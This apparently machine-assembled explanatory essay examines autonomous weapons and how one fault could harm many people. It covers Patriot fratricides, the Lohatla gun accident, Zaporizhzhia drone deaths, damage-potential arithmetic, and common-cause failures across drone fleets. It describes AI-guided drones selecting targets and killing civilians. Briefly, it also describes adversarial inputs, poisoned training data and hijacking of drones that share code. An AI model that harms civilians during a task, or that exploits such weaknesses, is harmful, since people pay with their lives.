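# Autonomous military robots and the risk of a single battlefield failure affecting very large numbers of people

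## Battlefield robots, softbots and ethical failure

Autonomous military robots do some of their work in combat without a person steering them. They range from gun turrets on warships to small exploding drones, and armies increasingly use them alongside programs that sift intelligence and propose targets. Most debate about them concerns whether a machine can follow the law of war, and who is to blame when it does not. A narrower question is how one wrong act by such a system could harm a very large number of people, and how confident its users should be in it before they let it act.

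### Robots, softbots and autonomous weapons

Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Office of Naval Research, defined a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. By "thinks" they meant some sort of deliberation beyond a bare trigger, and they set aside whether machines have thoughts in any deeper sense. A landmine senses weight and explodes, but it does not qualify because only a pressure switch connects the two. Anyone who counts it as a robot must also count a tripwire. A remote-controlled toy car is not a robot either, because the child makes all its decisions. The Predator, an armed American aircraft used heavily in Afghanistan, does qualify because it could navigate to its coordinates without help, even though a distant operator released its missiles. A battlefield robot is therefore a machine that senses, processes what it senses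 and acts in combat, with or without a person directing it, and many such robots do not choose targets.

A softbot is a software agent without a body. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) expected softbots to join robots in hospitals and meant their scheme for ethical control to cover both. In war, a softbot may act inside computer networks or recommend targets. Software that recommends targets or actions but leaves the formal decision to a person is called a decision-support system. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, journalists at +972 Magazine and the Guardian described two Israeli programs, Lavender and The Gospel, that generate and rank targets for a person to approve. The Israeli military rejects that description and calls Lavender a database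 for cross-referencing intelligence.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human choice of each target. This definition follows *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that sets American policy on such weapons. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which watches over the law of war, uses a similar definition and adds that the user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. Such a weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence, as the Turkish broadcaster Anews noted in November 2026. Drones whose remote operators make all the decisions about force do not qualify. The American directive excludes cyber capabilities, so it does not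 cover a softbot that attacks a power grid, however much damage it does.

### Three kinds of control

With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person approves each attack. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in which a pilot from the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law flew a small drone towards an old car and selected it as the target. A red flash on the monitor confirmed the lock. The pilot then let go of the control stick, and the drone's computer steered it to the car. On the battlefield, the computer takes over for the last 500 metres of the flight. The person may also approve a group of targets. Under the Pentagon's directive, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but selecting a model of tank is too general to count, because the drone would then choose which tank of that model to attack.

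A supervised weapon selects its own targets, but a person can halt its attacks under way. The Department of Defense's definition requires that operators be able to stop such a weapon before it does unacceptable damage. Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects warships at close range, uses radar and a computer to find incoming missiles, track them, evaluate the threat, fire and check for a kill. The crew can switch it off, but they have only seconds to intervene when a missile has slipped past the ship's other defences.

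Nobody can step in before a fully autonomous weapon finishes its task. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others, bound for a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Hindustan Times, the software picked its target, most likely a set of propane tanks. The drone missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three people.

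Soldiers and officials often describe weapons as having a human in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. These are not agreed legal categories, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), and the degree of human control depends on how an army uses the weapon as well as on its design. The Pentagon calls both supervised and fully autonomous weapons "autonomous". The same weapon can also move between categories. The SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung developed for the border between the two Koreas, can fire on a soldier's command or by itself.

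### Three rules of the law of war

The law of war already applies to what people and states do with autonomous weapons.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian buildings from military ones, and to aim only at military targets. A related rule bans attacks on fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Under the rule of proportionality, even an attack on a legitimate target is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions to spare civilians where feasible, by checking the target, choosing weapons and timing with civilians in mind, and calling off an attack that turns out to be wrong.

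Engineers can sometimes reduce the first problem by choosing where to place a weapon. Lin and colleagues explained that the army posting an SGR-A1 presumes anyone who enters the demilitarised zone is an enemy, so the gun does not have to tell friend from foe. That presumption would fail on a city street, and even in the zone it would be wrong about a defector walking south with raised hands. Proportionality is harder still, because it requires weighing civilian deaths against military gain, and no sensor measures either.

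### What counts as an ethical failure

An ethical failure is an action or omission by a system that violates the law of war or the ethical code meant to govern the system, whether or not any part has malfunctioned. Omissions count because a code contains duties as well as bans. Bringsjord and colleagues wanted proof that a robot takes only permissible actions and that it performs all obligatory ones, except where actions tie or conflict. A drone that continues its attack on a tank after a school bus pulls up beside it violates the second condition because it fails to abort.

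American policy relies on a different idea, the unintended engagement. The directive defines this as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. This definition depends largely on what the commander wanted, while an ethical failure is judged against the law or the code. The two standards usually agree, but they differ when a commander wants something unlawful.

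The number of civilians killed does not determine whether a system failed, because the law permits some collateral harm. For example, a strike on an ammunition dump that kills two people in a nearby house is lawful, though terrible, if proper precautions were taken and the harm was not excessive relative to the military gain. A system that has killed only soldiers may still have failed badly.

A robot whose gun jams has malfunctioned mechanically, but this is not an ethical failure because the robot has done nothing forbidden. In October 2007, a semi-autonomous cannon used by the South African army malfunctioned and fired on the army's own soldiers, killing nine and wounding 14. Any code that a designer would write for such a gun forbids firing on its own side, so that event was both a malfunction and an ethical failure.

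A drone attack can be illegal even when nothing malfunctions. The camera may work, the software may correctly recognise an enemy uniform and the shot may land where it should, but the law plainly forbids the attack if the soldier is surrendering. Human approval does not remove this problem, because a soldier may surrender after a pilot has lawfully selected them. If jamming has cut the radio link by then, only the drone's own software could break off the attack.

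A drone that obeys an unlawful order is difficult to classify. A commander who orders an attack on a village market commits a crime, and a drone that merely flies where the operator steers it is the instrument of that crime. Calling this an ethical failure by the drone would shift some of the commander's blame to a machine. But if the designers programmed the drone to refuse attacks on civilians and it attacks anyway, the system has failed too, and the commander is no less guilty. Lin and colleagues considered this kind of refusal when they asked whether a robot should be able to disobey an order to fire on a house where civilians greatly outnumber insurgents. The Pentagon's term does not cover this case, because the commander intended the engagement.

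In the last case, a missile works correctly and hits its planned target, but the building is a school that has been wrongly listed as a barracks. If a softbot put the school on the list, the softbot failed, and it did so before anyone launched a weapon. If a clerk did it, the error is human, and its legal standing depends on whether the attackers took feasible steps to check the target. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* mentions a Pentagon investigation into a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. The strike gives an idea of how many people one wrong entry could kill, but Bloomberg gave no cause for it, so it is not evidence of a faulty list.

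### What armies use in late 2026

Drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes in Ukraine, according to the country's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, cited in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). With machine-vision drones, a person usually picks the target and software completes the attack, and both armies now do this routinely. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for as little as $150 and says it raises hit rates two to five times.

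Weapons that choose their own targets are also in use, on evidence that is good but comes mostly from one side. The missing antennas at Zaporizhzhia prove little by themselves, because a drone without a radio link could be following a preprogrammed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* pointed out. The stronger evidence is the code that Ukrainian specialists read from an unencrypted computer of the same type, because it specified which objects to attack. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind, provided that the findings hold up. By October, Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhiy Beskrestnov was reporting dozens of drones a day near Zaporizhzhia that can navigate and find targets themselves, according to UA.News'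 *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. Ukraine also has such weapons, and Fedorov said that it had tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea against fuel stores and military vehicles without killing any civilians, according to Censor.net's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*.

The Zaporizhzhia deaths were not obviously an ethical failure by the machine. The drone missed, which is a matter of accuracy. The more serious question is why people trained software to attack propane tanks and sent it to a petrol station in a city. If the station was not a lawful target, the ethical failure was the order to attack it.

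As far as public evidence shows, more versatile machines are not yet in use. In March 2026 Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* quoted a New York Times finding that no weapon could yet stay out for long periods and identify, rank and pursue several categories of target on its own. The July strike is consistent with this, because the drone flew to a place its operators had picked and looked for a type of object it had learned to recognise. In the United States, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, but according to targeting doctrine approved in April, future wars may require completely autonomous systems. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a proposed American command for autonomous warfare that is still a concept, with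 a target date of October 2027. The US Army wants to field autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028.

### The argument in three premises

The worry about scale rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Systems of this kind will sometimes fail ethically.
2. One such failure can harm very many people.
3. The confidence that people require before a system acts should rise with the harm it could do.

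If all three are true, some systems need far stronger evidence behind them than others before anyone lets them act.

The first premise is hard to deny. Teams write programs of millions of lines that no single member knows in full, and the parts can interact in ways that nobody has tested. A robot's decision to use lethal force will also rest on probabilities, as Lin and colleagues stressed, so some of those decisions will be wrong. Robots could behave better than human soldiers and still fail in these ways. In a US Army survey in Iraq, about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating a non-combatant when it was not necessary.

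The recorded cases give the second premise too little support. The South African cannon killed nine people and the Zaporizhzhia drone killed three. A civilian failure offers a more worrying precedent. In 2003 a fallen tree set off a chain of computer-initiated blackouts that affected tens of millions of people in the United States and Canada. Whether a weapon could do comparable harm depends on its damage potential, which is the harm it can do before someone corrects it or it can do no more. It also depends on whether a fault can spread to other machines, lead to attacks on one target after another, or draw states into a wider war.

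Bringsjord and colleagues asserted the third premise almost in passing, and the confidence they require amounts to a guarantee. The Department of Defense accepts a milder version. It wants systems tested to a standard that fits the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, but insists that minimising failure does not mean never attacking. "Confidence" can also mean two things. Target confidence is the probability, at the moment of decision, that a particular target may lawfully be attacked. System assurance is the justified confidence, before anyone uses a system, that it will fail no more often than a stated rate under stated conditions. A drone's software might assign a 95% probability that a vehicle is a lawful target even though nobody has checked how often it is right when it gives that figure.

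## How much harm one weapon can do before it is stopped

A weapon that goes wrong keeps doing harm until somebody stops it or it runs out of ammunition or targets. The fullest account of the consequences is *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016). Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assumed for the sake of argument that an autonomous weapon behaves lawfully under most conditions, and asked what happens when it does not.

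On this account, risk depends on how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. Damage potential concerns only how bad it would be, so a weapon that almost never fails can still have a very high damage potential.

### What damage potential depends on

The first variable is the hazard of the task, meaning what the weapon carries, what it attacks and where. A weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one that fires a taser. One that targets people endangers civilians more than one that attacks only tanks or radars.

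The next factor is the time between the failure and its correction, which depends on how the weapon is controlled. It is shortest for a semi-autonomous weapon, which pauses after each attack, and longest for a fully autonomous one. With a supervised weapon, someone has to notice the failure, work out what is wrong and act. Noticing can be the slowest step even when people are watching. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open.

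The faster a weapon attacks, the more harm it can do before it is stopped. Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic, where giving an inattentive passenger a steering wheel provides "merely the illusion of control". The harm also depends on how much ammunition the weapon carries and how large an area it covers. A weapon that roams widely will come across more things it could wrongly attack.

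Scharre did not combine these variables in a formula, but a rough upper bound is easy to write down:

harm ≤ h × min(M, A, N)

Here h is the harm from one wrong attack, M is the number of shots on board, A is the number of attacks the weapon can make before someone corrects it, and N is the number of false targets within its reach. The smallest of M, A and N limits the number of wrong attacks. If a weapon carries two missiles, halving the operator's reaction time may not reduce the harm, because the weapon could still fire both before the operator reacts.

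### Four weapons that hunt radars

Scharre compared four weapons that attack enemy radars, two real and two hypothetical, and supposed that all four used the same sensor and the same faulty targeting program.

The HARM is a homing missile that a crew fires at a known or likely radar. It flies for about four and a half minutes and can search only a small patch of ground. A fault matters only if a friendly or civilian object lies inside that patch during the short time the seeker is active. If the missile hits the wrong thing, the crew can choose not to fire another.

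The Harpy is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. It can stay up for more than two and a half hours, over thirty times as long as the HARM missile, and its operators need to know only roughly where the target radars are. It is therefore more likely than the HARM to encounter something that its program misidentifies. But it has only one warhead, so it can hit only one wrong target. Its operators can stop launching more Harpies, although they may be unable to recall those already in the air.

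The third weapon is a hypothetical drone that searches as widely as a Harpy but reports each target to a controller by radio, perhaps with a picture, and fires only after approval. Scharre put its damage potential close to the HARM's. The fourth is the same drone without the controller. It could attack several radars in one flight and return to base, where a crew could rearm it. It might fly for 8 to 24 hours and cover thousands of miles. If its program failed, it could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, and if nobody noticed the fault after it landed, it could take off again with a full load.

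The program is the same in all four, so it is equally likely to misread a given object in each. The harm differs only because the weapons have different amounts of freedom. The people who launch them also make different judgements. A HARM crew can consider that a particular radar stands beside a block of flats, while a Harpy crew can judge only whether radars somewhere in the area are worth attacking.

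The harm rating for the third weapon is a bit too low. It assumes that the controller will notice the fault, but a controller who sees the same misleading data as the program may approve the attack. Scharre conceded that a person may learn of a failure only after it has done harm. Requiring the controller's approval still prevents the second wrong attack and later ones, but whether it prevents the first depends on what the controller can see.

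### One fault under three kinds of control

An example with invented numbers makes the differences clearer. Suppose a targeting program misclassifies city buses as missile launchers. The program runs in three weapons, each of which carries eight missiles and can fire every 12 seconds. Buses are plentiful, and each wrong strike kills ten people.

If the weapon needs approval for each strike, the operator sees the label "launcher", approves one strike, then sees a burning bus and refuses the rest. Ten people die. If the weapon is supervised and the operator needs 30 seconds from the first strike to halt it, it fires at 0, 12 and 24 seconds, and 30 people die. If the weapon is out of contact for an hour, it has time for 300 attacks but carries only eight missiles. It fires the last one after 84 seconds, and 80 people die.

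The speed of attack changes the picture a good deal. The table gives the number of wrong strikes at three speeds.

| Control | One shot every 10 minutes | One shot every 12 seconds | One shot every second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for approval | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Supervised, 30-second reaction | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Out of contact for an hour | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Supervision limits the harm from the slow weapon as well as approval does, but it does not limit the harm from the fast one. At one shot every 12 seconds, doubling the load to 16 missiles would double the deaths from the weapon that is out of contact, but would not change the deaths from the supervised weapon or the one that needs approval.

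These figures are upper limits, because they assume that the program is wrong every time. If it were wrong about one target in five, eight missiles would produce 1.6 wrong strikes on average. The first row also assumes an attentive operator. An operator who approves whatever the program proposes, as can happen with long target lists, provides no more protection than having no operator.

### The Patriot batteries in 2003

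Patriot is an American air-defence system that uses radar and a computer to track and classify approaching objects, and fires missiles to intercept them. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator halts it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. As it descended, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributory factors. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although Iraq's own weapons would have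 justified much tighter ones. The Tornado's identification system, which should have answered the battery's electronic challenge, had a fault that the crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They were trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. According to Scharre, the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode, with a person in the loop throughout, and the operator accepted the computer's identification. American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according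 to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which a Patriot shot down on 2 April, killing the pilot. Accounts of the incident conflict. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, found that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. The operators grew more confident as they heard each other's reports, and the command centre ordered two missiles fired.

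Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who led a later Army study of the Patriot crews, gave a different version in *Patriot Wars*. In this account, electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the non-existent target and found the F/A-18.

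The two versions differ on whether anyone meant to shoot. Hawley's explains how operators could confuse a plane with a much faster missile, which Central Command's summary left open, but it is not conclusive. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, had earlier described the jet itself as misclassified. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

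Commanders tried twice to stop the failures. After the Tornado shootdown, they had batteries put their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before firing. According to Hawley, an officer removed this safeguard with a single order without understanding its effect. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This worked, and Patriot fired no more missiles in that war. Fortunately, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down, because they often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission and the restriction had left Patriot largely unable to stop them.

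The death toll seems to have stayed at three mainly because the batteries seldom fired. American units had only 11 engagements, nine against real missiles and two, an appalling proportion, against friendly aircraft. Each of those aircraft also had only one or two people aboard. Quick correction was not the reason, since about ten days passed between the first wrong shot and the second.

Scharre argued that a Patriot with nobody able to halt it could have shot down many more aircraft. This is plausible, because coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the war and the conditions behind the Tornado's loss could easily have recurred. The day after that loss, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to the plane. But nobody can say how many more aircraft a fully autonomous Patriot would have hit.

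### The Oerlikon gun in 2007

Lin and colleagues described the South African cannon that killed nine soldiers in 2007 as semi-autonomous, but the official findings make it a much weaker example of a robot gone wrong.

The gun was a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon, one of eight standing in a row during a training exercise at Lohatla. It had an electric mode, in which a computer kept the barrels within set boundaries. However, the defence minister, Lekota (2007), told parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* that all eight guns were on manual, in which the crew aims at a target and then clamps the barrel in position. The gun at the right-hand end jammed and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, it swung all the way to the left, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shells in under a second. The burst ran down the whole line of guns, which stood 20 metres apart,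 killing nine people and injuring 15, one more than Lin and colleagues reported.

Press accounts of the burst differ widely. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007) reported in *9 killed in army horror* that the gun fired hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, gave the minister's figure of eight shells in two seconds. The minister's figure is the best available. It also fits the scale of the harm better, since each magazine held 137 rounds and emptying them would have taken a much longer burst.

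A board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that the connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. The board and the police ruled out both a software fault and human negligence. Richard Young, a defence technology executive whom Engelbrecht interviewed, disputed the finding on negligence. He said the available information suggested the crew had not fitted end-stops, which physically keep a gun from turning outside a set arc. An opposition politician, Pieter Groenewald, raised a similar question about the gun's static safety pins in Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*.

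The burst was over before anyone could have reacted to stop the gun. The length of the burst and the number of people standing to the left limited the harm. Afterwards the army stopped all firing of its 35-millimetre anti-aircraft guns until it knew the cause, according to a ministerial reply published by People's Assembly.

The Lohatla accident is little help in estimating how often targeting programs fail, because no software chose a target. It does show how little a human supervisor can do about a fast weapon, since even a two-second reaction would have been too slow.

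### What a person can stop

Scharre distinguished three jobs that people do in an attack: operating the weapon, judging whether the attack is right, and stepping in if something goes wrong. Machines can take over the first job more easily than the other two. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases, divides the work this way. Its computer tracks the incoming shell and marks off no-fire zones around friendly aircraft, and a person then confirms that the target is a shell and that the sky is clear. Scharre compared this person to a circuit breaker that keeps one failure from carrying over into the next attack.

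Hawley is much less hopeful, after more than 35 years of work on such systems. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. One American general described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If the crew is poorly trained, he regards the system as fully automated in practice.

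Scharre and Hawley disagree less than they seem to. Scharre argues mainly that people can keep a weapon from repeating an error, while Hawley worries mainly that they will miss the first one. The Patriot record supports both views. The crews did not catch either mistake in time, but people eventually stopped the batteries from making a third.

People can sometimes catch the first error too. In April 1999, an American crew over Serbia was steering a bomb towards what it believed was a radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the bomb's camera cleared enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds to go, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The officer had even less time than the Patriot crew but could see the actual target, while the Patriot crew saw a symbol on a screen that the computer had already labelled as a missile. A person is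 a much better safeguard when they have some information that the faulty program has not already interpreted.

### Limits on a single weapon

Designers and commanders can also limit the harm in advance. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field.

A time cap ends the weapon's search after a set period, such as ten minutes. This works well for weapons that find targets slowly. The HARM's short flight imposes such a cap. But a ten-minute cap does not limit the harm from a weapon that can fire everything it has in 84 seconds.

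A cap on area confines the weapon to a set zone, which reduces the number of false targets it can meet, provided its navigation is accurate. An enemy can shift the zone by feeding the weapon false navigation signals, and civilians can walk into it. The Oerlikon had computerised boundaries in one of its two modes and a clamp in the other, but at Lohatla the gun turned anyway because a part had broken. That is a good argument for a second barrier, such as an end-stop, that does not depend on the same part.

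A cap on target type is weakest where it is most needed, when the system wrongly reports a permitted target. In Iraq, Patriot was assigned to shoot down missiles, not aircraft, but it shot down two aircraft because the system reported missiles. Similarly, a rule against attacking buses does not help when the program has labelled a bus a missile launcher. The cap is more useful against a weapon that recognises objects correctly but has too broad a list of things to attack.

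A cap on the number of attacks is cruder but more robust, because the weapon can apply it without recognising anything or receiving a signal. A Harpy is destroyed when it strikes, so it cannot make more than one attack whatever its program does. The cap does not prevent a disaster if one attack is enough to cause it, or if an army launches more weapons. It also gives the army less for its money, since a drone with eight missiles that may fire only two must return with six unused.

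A stop command works only if someone realises it is needed and the signal reaches the weapon. Jamming can cut a radio link, and radio works poorly under water. Today's supervised weapons mostly avoid these communication problems because their crews are on the same ship or base. The controls run through wires, and the crew can physically disable the weapon if all else fails. A distant operator has to rely on software, and an enemy who hacks the weapon may also disable the stop command.

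Designers therefore have to decide what a weapon does when it loses contact. Scharre described three options. A "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets that a person has already approved. A "fail-dangerous" weapon does the same but may also defend itself with limited force. A "fail-deadly" weapon chooses new targets by itself. A self-deactivating weapon goes further than the fail-safe option and shuts down or destroys itself after losing contact or reaching a time limit. This is probably the best protection when contact is lost, but it fails if the fault has also disabled the timer or the shutdown mechanism. An enemy can also easily defeat the weapon by jamming it. Armies that face heavy jamming will be tempted to choose the deadlier settings, even though their stop commands are the least likely to get through.

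### Can one small drone kill many people?

Most drones in use today are small, carry one explosive charge and destroy themselves when they attack. A sceptic might therefore doubt that one of them could kill a large number of people, and think the risk is overblown.

The sceptic is largely right about a single light weapon. M is one in the formula above, so the weapon cannot attack a second time, no matter how fast its software is or how long the radio silence lasts. The Zaporizhzhia drone killed three people. A small drone can do more harm if it hits something explosive, such as the propane tanks that the Zaporizhzhia drone probably missed, but this depends on the surroundings and is equally true of a badly aimed mortar shell.

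The objection does not apply to heavier weapons. Scharre contrasted a quadcopter carrying a pistol with an intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of ordnance. If both were fully autonomous and failed, only the bomber could kill hundreds of people. The objection also does not apply to every weapon that fires one missile at a time. The Patriot missiles of 2003 killed one or two people each because they hit military jets. Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 for unrelated reasons, was carrying 228 people. If an air-defence battery misclassified an airliner of that size, one missile could kill everyone on board.

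The number of weapons in use matters as much as the payload each one carries. Scharre urged armies to consider the combined damage potential of every weapon of a given type in operation at once, because identical machines tend to share their flaws. A fault that causes one drone to kill three people is a small accident by the standards of war, but the same fault in a thousand drones on the same night could kill thousands.

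## How one fault can reach many machines at once

Identical drones share their flaws because they run the same software. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one shared source makes several machines fail at once. Scharre gives the example of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, which had 13 backup generators in 2011. An earthquake cut the plant off from the power grid, and the resulting tsunami topped the flood walls and knocked out 12 of the generators. Having 13 generators gave the plant little more protection than one would have against a wave higher than the walls.

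Scharre argues that an army of people has some natural protection against this kind of failure, because different people in the same situation often come to different conclusions. One soldier's mistake can kill many people, but thousands of soldiers along a front will almost never make exactly the same mistake, whereas copies of a program generally will if they receive the same input.

Soldiers can also fail together, because they share training, orders and radio networks. In Central Command's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the Patriot operators reinforced each other's mistake. A criminal order can also lead a whole unit to attack civilians. But some soldiers hesitate or refuse, while copies of a program don't vary in this way unless someone designs them to.

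### A thousand drones

Suppose an army sends 1,000 drones on a mission, and each has a 1% chance of attacking something it should not.

If the failures are independent, about ten drones fail per mission, and between 4 and 16 fail on about 96% of missions. The chance that 100 or more fail is less than 1 in 10^62.

Now suppose one shared fault causes all the failures. On 99 missions in 100 no drones fail, and on the other, all 1,000 fail. The average is still ten failures per mission. Anyone who looks only at that average, or at the failure rate of a single drone, will conclude that the two fleets are equally safe.

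Real fleets lie in between. Suppose that a tenth of each drone's risk comes from a shared fault and the rest from faults in that drone alone. The shared fault then disables the whole fleet on one mission in 1,000, and on the other missions about nine drones fail separately. The average number of failures stays the same, but the chance of 100 or more rises to one in 1,000. An army that flew such a mission every day could expect the whole fleet to fail about once every three years.

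A shared condition can also raise the risk for every drone without making them all fail. Suppose fog covers one mission in 20 and raises each drone's failure rate from about 0.26% to 15%. A fleet of 1,000 drones would again average ten failures per mission, but about 150 would fail on a foggy mission.

| Source of the failures | Average per mission | Ordinary mission | Chance of 100 or more | Chance of all 1,000 |
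|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate faults only | 10 | about 10 | below 1 in 10^62 | practically none |
| One tenth of the risk shared | 10 | about 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Fog on one mission in 20 | 10 | 2 or 3 | about 1 in 20 | practically none |
| One shared fault only | 10 | 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

On an ordinary day, the fleet with a single shared fault has the best record because none of its machines fail. Fog almost never makes the whole fleet fail, but it makes hundreds of machines fail together more often than the single shared fault does. Failures therefore don't have to be completely, or even strongly, correlated to cause most of the damage.

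### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

One well-measured case comes from civilian software. The American security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that watches customers' computers for intruders. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released a routine update for Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. Machines that received it crashed and kept restarting. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reported Microsoft's estimate that about 8.5 million machines were affected. That was under 1% of all Windows devices, but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines.

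CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the crash to a miscount. A feature that the company released in February was defined with 21 inputs, but the code that ran it supplied only 20. This caused no harm for five months because every set of detection rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never read it. One of the July rules required a particular value, so the program tried to read an input that did not exist, and the whole computer crashed.

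Automated tests, a stress test and several live releases had not exposed the miscount because they all used the same permissive setting. A separate checking program passed the July rules because it was also written on the assumption of 21 inputs. The company then released the update without trying it on a small group of customers first. By 29 July about 99% of the Windows machines were back online.

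A weapon could easily have this kind of fault. If a drone's computer crashes, the drone will probably fall or miss, which can be disastrous for troops relying on it but is fairly safe for civilians. A drone that flies normally but misidentifies targets is more dangerous, and nothing as obvious as a crash alerts its operators.

Faults also spread through office computers and drones at different speeds. Office computers are online all day, so a bad file can reach millions of them quickly. Drones that sit in crates or fly without a radio link receive both updates and corrections more slowly. Another difference is that no enemy was trying to cause the CrowdStrike crash. The case is good evidence that a shared fault can pass many layers of checks, but it can't be used to estimate how often a fleet of weapons would attack the wrong thing.

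### Training data, surroundings, enemies and messages

Drones learn to recognise objects from example pictures. If the examples contain no ambulances in army green, every drone trained on them has the same gap, including drones from another manufacturer that bought the same pictures. *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley, 2018), a paper for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned that programs trained this way behave unpredictably when they encounter something new and are usually bad at estimating their own certainty. An enemy can also create a gap by slipping misleading examples into the training data.

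Sometimes the surroundings trigger the fault. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line and all their onboard computers shut down. Scharre reports that the air force nearly lost the aircraft. The crossing was predictable, but testing had not revealed how the software would respond. Having a different pilot in each aircraft did not protect the group, because the computers all failed in the same way.

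A weakness shared by many machines can go a long time without causing harm if nothing triggers it. Sixty Patriot batteries served in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the system meant to identify friendly aircraft to them performed "very poorly", a problem already known from training exercises. Nearly all friendly aircraft still flew past the batteries unharmed.

An enemy can deliberately search for inputs that trigger a fault. Eckersley describes a turtle with markings that led computer-vision programs to label it a rifle. Such tricks are easiest for an attacker who can inspect the program, so an enemy who recovers one intact drone can practise on it and then use the result against the rest. Similarly, someone who breaks into one drone may be able to seize all those that run the same code. Vision programs have improved since 2018, but even quite accurate ones would carry these risks if every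 drone ran the same copy.

Lastly, a fault can spread through faulty messages, because drones that act on each other's conclusions can fail together even when their software differs. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, reserved the word "swarm" for drones that change their behaviour in response to one another, as distinct from a mass of drones that people steer or program separately. In a 2021 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Kallenborn warned that one drone's error could spread across a whole swarm, and that inaccurate reports from many drones could add up to a collective mistake. Russia's V2U attack drones offer a modest example. According to *Stronger together*, their wings have different colours that mark their order of attack, and a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move ahead of its turn and lead its followers to do the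 same.

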